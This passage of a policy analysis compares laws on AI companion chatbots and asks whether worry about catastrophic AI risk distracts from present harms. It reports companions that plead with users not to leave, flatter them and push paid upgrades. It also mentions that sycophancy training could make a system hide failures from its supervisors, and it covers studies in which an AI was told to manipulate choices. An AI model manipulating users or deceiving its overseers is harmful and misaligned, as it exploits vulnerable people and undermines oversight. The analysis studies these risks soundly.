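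Italy's data protection authority used older privacy law against Replika. In February 2023, it ordered Replika's owner to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million, partly for using the data without a proper legal basis and lacking effective age checks. Regulators can therefore use privacy law against a companion app without proving that it harmed anyone, but privacy law doesn't limit how affectionate the chatbot may be.

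Britain's Online Safety Act targets illegal content and content harmful to children. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make, which leaves out some companions that talk privately to one person. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover messages that encourage suicide, but not messages that are merely possessive.

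In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm or suicide. The country's online safety regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

China's internet regulator proposed the most detailed rules on dependence. Its draft of December 2025 would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbidden providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It would also have required a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companionship. Much of the draft applied to adults, unlike most American rules on design.

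### An adult and a 15-year-old in the same conversation

Suppose a 40-year-old and a 15-year-old each say goodnight to the same companion in August 2027. It tells each of them that it will be lonely, reminds them that they wrote last week about feeling like a failure, and says that nobody else understands them. It then begs them not to go and says that a $10 upgrade would keep them close to it. The table assumes that the company knows both users' ages.

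| Part of the reply | 15-year-old in New York | 15-year-old in California | Adult in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be lonely | Banned | Company must take reasonable measures against it | No specific ban |
| Recalls last week's remark | Banned | Memory off unless a parent turns it on | No specific ban |
| Says nobody else understands | Probably banned | Company must take reasonable measures against it | No specific ban |
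| Begs the user to stay | Banned | Company must take reasonable measures against it | No specific ban |
| Asks for money to stay close | Probably banned | Company must take reasonable measures against it | General consumer law |

The adult has some protection. In both states, the company must have a suicide protocol and may have to disclose that the companion is an AI. If the company lied about what the $10 would buy, the adult could complain of deception. Since 2019, California has also banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But the company can comply with that law by saying that the companion is a bot, and labels and warnings do little to weaken a chatbot's influence.

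In the EU, both users could invoke the ban on manipulative techniques, and the teenager could also invoke the ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age. Neither ban would likely apply to a single goodnight message and a $10 purchase. If the same messages went on for months and the user gave up friends or savings, the case would be much stronger.

The 15-year-old would lose most of the American protection by passing as an adult. New York's law appears to excuse a company that used an approved method and had no actual knowledge of the user's age. Such a company could send a child every message in the example without breaking the new law.

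### How the banned features compare with the evidence

According to the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed her bill with "the most current research" on AI companions. That research supports some of the bill's bans much better than others.

The evidence best supports rules against pressing people to stay. De Freitas and colleagues found that such pressure makes people stay longer without adding to their enjoyment. But the most effective tactic, promising "one more thing", appeals to curiosity, so New York's ban on emotional appeals probably doesn't cover it. California's rule against discouraging breaks might. A company could also argue that the promise breaches no safety guardrail.

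The evidence on chatbots that claim emotions or form personal relationships with users is more mixed. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots increased users' attachment without measurably harming their health. Chat logs from people who developed delusions give a stronger reason for concern about chatbots that claim to be conscious, though the logs can't show what caused the delusions.

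Bans on flattery respond to evidence that it affects how people judge their own quarrels, but ordinary sycophantic advice isn't always harmful. California's ban on praise that is excessive and out of proportion fits this evidence better than New York's ban on any flattery. Teachers, for example, would still want a tutoring chatbot to tell pupils when they had done well.

The rules on memory have the least evidence behind them. In the UK trial and the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, memory did little to make people more attached to a chatbot, although it may matter more over several years. New York's version could also do harm because, read literally, it stops a chatbot from using what a child said about self-harm yesterday to respond more carefully today. California exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York has no such exception.

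Disclosure is the most common duty and probably one of the least effective. Most companion users already know that they are talking to an AI, and when Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested a banner saying so, it didn't measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. A reminder is easy to provide and might still help a confused user, but legislators shouldn't expect it to prevent attachment.

European law restricts targeting, which seems to add the least to persuasion. Conversation and the number of factual claims matter much more than a profile of the listener, and the rules on targeting don't limit either. Those rules still protect people's privacy, and they may prove more valuable if richer data from companions turns out to make targeting more effective.

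The strictest rules protect minors, but the UK trial and the farewell experiments recruited adults. Teenagers could be more susceptible than these results suggest, and legislators can reasonably act before anyone has tested this on children. The difference in protection is harder to justify by the evidence of harm, because many of the people in the reported cases of delusions were adults. Under most of these laws, a newly psychotic 26-year-old gets little more than a notice and a hotline number.

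### Free speech, privacy and age checks

Companies can argue that a chatbot's words are speech, and that the First Amendment protects both publishing and reading them. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are especially vulnerable to this argument because they depend on what the chatbot says. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have free speech rights.

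Supporters reply that these laws regulate product design, and that a company has no right to deceive a child about whether a machine loves the child. The Florida ruling in the Setzer case helps them a little, but a preliminary decision by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. The issue is still in dispute in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, where a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman is arguing that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Rules against specific conduct, such as asking a child for money to save a relationship, seem more likely to survive than a general ban on opinions.

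Businesses also object that such laws apply to useful tools. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final exemptions address part of this objection, but a tutor that can also chat about football may still fall under the law, and nearly every general assistant does. Companies might exclude minors instead of building a separate version for them. Some teenagers could then lose the only place where they talk about their problems, because many who ask chatbots for help when they are distressed tell nobody else.

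Age checks create a privacy problem for everyone, because adults may have to prove they aren't children by showing a document or their face to a company that also holds their most intimate conversations. The Character.AI bankruptcy shows how such records can end up for sale. California instead relies on a signal from the device or app store that gives only an age bracket. The Record notes that this doesn't require photo identification, unlike the more controversial laws in Texas and Utah. California's system protects privacy better but is easier to get around, for example with a parent's old tablet.

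Estimating age from someone's face or writing avoids documents but makes mistakes. Character.AI had about 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million were registered to minors. If an estimate were wrong for 10% of each group, the company would restrict:

minors: 2.1 million × 0.9 = 1.89 million

adults: 18.9 million × 0.1 = 1.89 million

Half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults, and 210,000 minors would still get the adult version. New York's requirement to offer a second method lets those adults correct the mistake, but it also gives minors another check to try to get past.

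## Whether catastrophic risk draws attention away from these harms

Some critics of the AI industry argue that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from everyday harms. This could explain why the law does so little to protect adults from AI companions and personalised persuasion. The evidence is weak for companions, because the states that led in regulating catastrophic risk were also among the first to regulate companions, and the lack of protection for adults has more obvious causes. The explanation fits persuasion better. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework, partly because it did not consider the risk severe enough.

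### The distraction argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Public attention, legislative time and research money are limited.
2. Catastrophe gets too large a share of them, because it is more dramatic and has powerful backers.
3. Governments and AI companies therefore build their rules and institutions around it.
4. Everyday harms go unregulated as a result.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes the fullest case that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. It responds to a May 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what to worry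 about. They expect manipulation to be among the present dangers that get less attention as a result. But they don't want research on extinction to stop, and they think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI, is already useful.

Critics in AI ethics had taken the second step two months earlier, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They also argued that describing chatbots as minds leads people to trust them uncritically. If so, talk of rogue AI could make people more likely to confide in chatbots and also distract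 regulators from the resulting harms.

*Big bang, low bar* points out that by the summer of 2023 the question of extinction had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that once policymakers assume human-level AI is coming, that assumption constrains all their other choices. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* says that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

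In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that concentrating on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a stronger claim to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of large technology companies. In their view, the story of an imminent AI takeover diverts regulators' attention from the economic and computing power these companies already hold.

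Most of these critics were concerned with bias, surveillance, exploited workers and corporate power, so the attention given to AI companions only partly tests their argument. Legislators could pay plenty of attention to chatbots used by teenagers and still neglect all of those problems.

### Shared causes and remedies

Others reply that present harms and catastrophic risks overlap. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage existing AI does to society and politics may make other existential risks worse, so even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to worry about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims more broadly that concerns about AI tend to reinforce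 one another.

Sycophancy is an example of a shared cause. Training on human approval can produce a chatbot that affirms a user's delusion, and it might also produce a more capable system that hides its failures from the people supervising it. Better training could reduce both problems. But many remedies address only one kind of harm. Switching off a companion's memory for children doesn't reduce the risk of biological weapons, and protecting a model from theft doesn't stop a companion from pressuring users to stay in a conversation. Some remedies may even conflict. Richards and colleagues warn that restricting the open release of models, which could make sense against a rogue AI, might also make AI systems less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

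*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal links in the distraction argument. Even if investment in AI has soared and technology executives dominate public debate, critics would still have to show that talk of extinction caused this and that it detracted from work on present harms. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. The paper accepts that executives who promote self-regulation while resisting laws could distract from current harms. It also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands, which would be surprising if they were using extinction risk to distract from such harms.

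### What frightening headlines do to public concern

The best direct test of the argument concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits.

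The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Each measure appeared in one of the first two experiments and again in the third, which was the largest.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
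|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (no clear effect) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (no clear effect) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

"No clear effect" here means no clear effect after adjusting for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument, and it did not recur. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Catastrophic risk does not seem to dominate how the public thinks about AI. Gilardi concludes that the debate should not be "either-or", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

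The experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people complacent about present harms. They are weaker evidence about competition between causes, because participants rated each risk separately and could rate all of them highly, whereas a committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to say which AI policies they supported, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

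The main limitation of the experiments is that the argument is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Voters can remain as concerned about chatbots as before while the officials who would have to act on that concern attend to other issues.

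### Laws on companions and laws on catastrophe

California and New York legislated on catastrophic AI risk and on AI companions at almost the same time. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, in September 2025, and the state's first companion law two weeks later. New York's first companion law took effect that November, a month before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on severe risks from such models. Both legislatures are unusually active on technology, which probably explains much of the overlap. But if work on catastrophic risk left too little legislative time for companions, these two states should have been slow to regulate them.

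SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has similar requirements. The newest companion laws are stricter about product design, because they ban particular kinds of message, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly leave design to the company.

Besides the twelve state companion laws, Tobey and colleagues count at least eight that deal only with mental health chatbots and restrict companies from presenting them as professionals or as able to provide professional care. Laws on catastrophic risk appear to be much rarer. Levy reports that Hochul signed New York's second companion law amid growing warnings about existential risk, and that states are now trying to rein in both chatbots and rogue advanced models. The warnings may have helped companion laws pass by making AI of any kind a more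 urgent political issue, though the timing alone doesn't show this.

But counting laws is a crude way to measure attention. A law that mainly requires a notice and a suicide protocol counts the same as New York's twelve bans, and most of the companion laws are not yet in force. A law that applies to five large developers may matter more than one that applies to hundreds of small apps. Penalties are hard to compare too. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation and New York's new companion law only $25,000, but the operator of a popular chatbot could break the companion law thousands of times in a day.

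Most importantly, a count of laws leaves out those that were never passed. Critics could accept every figure here and still argue that, without the fear of extinction, legislatures would have passed twenty companion laws and some protection for adults. Researchers could test this by asking legislative staff which bills they dropped and why, or by comparing the hours committees spent on each subject. The record makes a large distraction effect implausible, but it can't rule out a small one without such research.

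Enforcement against companion harms is also substantial. The Federal Trade Commission has questioned seven companies about their companions, Italy has fined Replika's owner, and eight states have jointly sued OpenAI. An activist quoted by Levy called that lawsuit the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company so far. Actions over catastrophic risk are harder to count because governments can also use national security powers or private agreements with companies, which leave less of a public record but would need to be included in a fair comparison.

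### Mandates and money

The history of public AI institutes is better evidence for the critics' view. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and three of its four discussions of risk were related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at about the same time. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government also renamed its institute that year and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

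The British institute has surveyed companion use and studied attachment and political persuasion, although neither government set up its institute to protect people from companion apps. An organisation built to study extreme risks can evidently study ordinary ones too, and may do it better than a small charity or a university department. But this work depends on how the institute's managers interpret its mandate, and they could drop it without breaking any promise.

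Budgets would show priorities more clearly if governments broke them down by type of harm. The taskforce that became the British institute started with £100 million, but that total doesn't show how much went to research on attachment and how much to research on biological weapons. Comparing only AI institutes would also be unfair, because consumer agencies, data protection authorities, state attorneys general and mental health services all deal with companions, and most of their spending would not appear in an AI budget.

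Charitable funding shows no sign that the 2023 warnings about human extinction from AI took money from critics of its present harms. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. These figures don't show how much the groups would have received without the extinction warnings, and little of the money was related to AI companions.

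### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the published frameworks in which large AI companies set out which dangers they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find one. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

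The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it. The company now tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way in which AI could cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
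- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same result, at that scale or cost, with tools that existed before advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. Severity seems the most likely. Persuasion may also fail the last condition, because shifts in opinion tend to fade, although a country can't easily rerun a manipulated election. It probably meets the measurability criterion, since researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

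When a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. That promise no longer covers persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.

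Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes catastrophic risk very seriously, objected that persuasion was not even among the "research categories" the company studies for possible tracking later. His objection complicates the idea of two rival camps, because the distraction argument says that people worried about extinction neglect persuasion.

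OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nine days after publishing the new framework. It would be wrong to blame the framework for the update. The old persuasion category covered a model's ability to change people's minds, and a test for that might easily have missed a model that flattered people about what they already thought.

Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a critical level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with people, and so cause harm on a severe scale. That wording could cover a companion that slowly changes what someone believes. But Google calls the level exploratory and treats manipulation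 as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model against other people.

Google has done substantial research to support this. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told an AI to manipulate people's choices about investments and dietary supplements, among other things, and measured how often it tried and how often it succeeded. The AI was least effective on health topics. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so the results are weak evidence of what a companion could do to someone who trusts it. Google says it is exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically, which would be closer to the situation of a companion's user.

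### Manipulation in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies that sign it can meet those duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They should also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

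In the EU, rules built largely around extreme risks have therefore brought attention back to manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, but in May 2026 it published a second framework that explains how it complies with the European code and SB 53, and that includes harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

The new commitment lacks detail, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It sets no tiers for manipulation, does not specify how much would be too much, and describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use its models after release, which makes sense for influence operations that may be visible only across many accounts.

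OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. They don't include a companion that pleads with a user not to leave. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to companies that provide the most powerful models, not to the AI systems that others build with them. A small company that runs its companion app on another company's model would normally be subject to the AI Act's separate ban on manipulative systems instead.

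### Harms below the threshold

A threshold for severe harm can exclude problems that are small for each person but large in total:

total harm = number of people affected × average harm per person

If biased product recommendations cost each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users $2 a year, the total would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion that OpenAI's governance framework gives as an example of severe harm. But the $1 billion figure applies to losses from a single incident, and these would be a billion separate losses of $2. The recommendations would have to cost each user $200 for the total to reach $200 billion, which is at the lower end of what the Preparedness Framework calls severe.

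The same problem arises with deaths. If chatbots contributed to one extra death a year for every ten million of those users, 100 people would die each year. That is twice the governance framework's figure of 50, but the deaths would again be separate incidents. A rate of one in 100,000 would mean 10,000 deaths a year, enough to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework, which does not require the deaths to come from a single incident. These rates are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real one. But even the higher rate is too low for the existing trials to detect, so a harm could meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold and still go unnoticed.

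Another obstacle besides size is that these frameworks mostly assess what a model is able to do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon. Companions usually cause concern because of what they tend to do, such as flattering people or claiming to miss them, and a fairly weak model can do that. The frameworks also cover malicious users and models that escape their developers' control. They have no obvious place for a company that makes its own chatbot clingy to sell subscriptions, because nobody is misusing the model and it is behaving as intended.

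A high threshold makes sense because a framework that can stop a company from releasing a model would be unworkable if every minor harm triggered it. OpenAI says it handles less severe risks elsewhere. But companies usually don't publish a level at which they must act on lesser harms. Google has done so for some risks. In 2026 it introduced "tracked" levels, with lighter safeguards, for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and models that might undermine human control. Google has none yet for manipulation or cyberattacks, but says it may add more.

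### Other explanations for the gaps

Adults are weakly protected for several reasons unrelated to worry about extinction. One is that the harm is spread thinly across many people. Someone who sees friends a little less often, or pays slightly too much for a flight, may never notice the loss or think it worth complaining about. Policymakers therefore seldom hear from the thousands of adults who are slightly worse off, though they do hear from bereaved parents.

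Because causation is disputed, a legislator who knows how small the average effects in trials are, and how little case reports can prove, could reasonably hesitate to restrict a product that many adults enjoy. Evidence about catastrophic risk is uncertain too, but lawmakers often accept weaker evidence when the harm would be irreversible. Critics may really be objecting to this difference in the standard of proof, and that disagreement would persist even if lawmakers had unlimited attention.

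A ban on flattery is also easier to challenge under American free speech law than a rule requiring a company to publish its safety plans, especially if the ban applies to adults who chose a flattering AI companion.

Business opposition affects laws on both catastrophic risk and AI companions. Newsom vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and a strict bill on children's use of companions in 2025. Technology companies had fought both bills, and he signed milder laws on each subject. Federal opposition has a similar effect. Levy reports that President Trump has dismissed concerns about AI and warned states not to regulate it. His executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety but not for catastrophic risk. Campaigners for safer advanced models and campaigners for better protection of adult users therefore have the same opponents, and may gain more from working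 together than from competing for attention.

### Children, adults and persuasion

The argument that catastrophic risk draws attention away from these harms is wrong about recent American law on children's use of AI companions. Most of the companion laws add duties towards minors, and most enforcement has concerned children. Protecting children appeals to both parties, and the victims are identifiable. Critics could still say that legislators acted late, after children had died, but legislators' many years of arguing about social media seem a likelier reason for the delay than fear of superintelligence.

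Adults who use companions get less attention than the evidence warrants, particularly those at risk of delusions, but there is little sign that concern about catastrophic risk is the reason. Legislatures that took up bills on children's use of chatbots could have included adults in them with almost no extra legislative time, and mostly chose not to. Doubts about causation, respect for adults' choices and the First Amendment better explain that choice. The attention given to children may also be part of the problem, if legislators feel they have dealt with companions once minors are protected.

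The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Concern about elections has led European law and Google's framework to cover political manipulation, though with vaguer standards than for weapons. But in 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying that it did not fit a framework for severe harm. This is the clearest example of a severity threshold leading a company to drop a risk, although OpenAI might have dropped persuasion anyway, because it is hard to say where good argument ends and manipulation begins.

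Commercial persuasion gets the least attention of these harms. A chatbot that steers a billion people towards slightly worse purchases is unlikely to reach any threshold for catastrophic risk, and most companion laws would not apply to a shopping assistant. General consumer law covers false claims, but in experiments chatbots sold sponsored products mainly by what they emphasised and left out.
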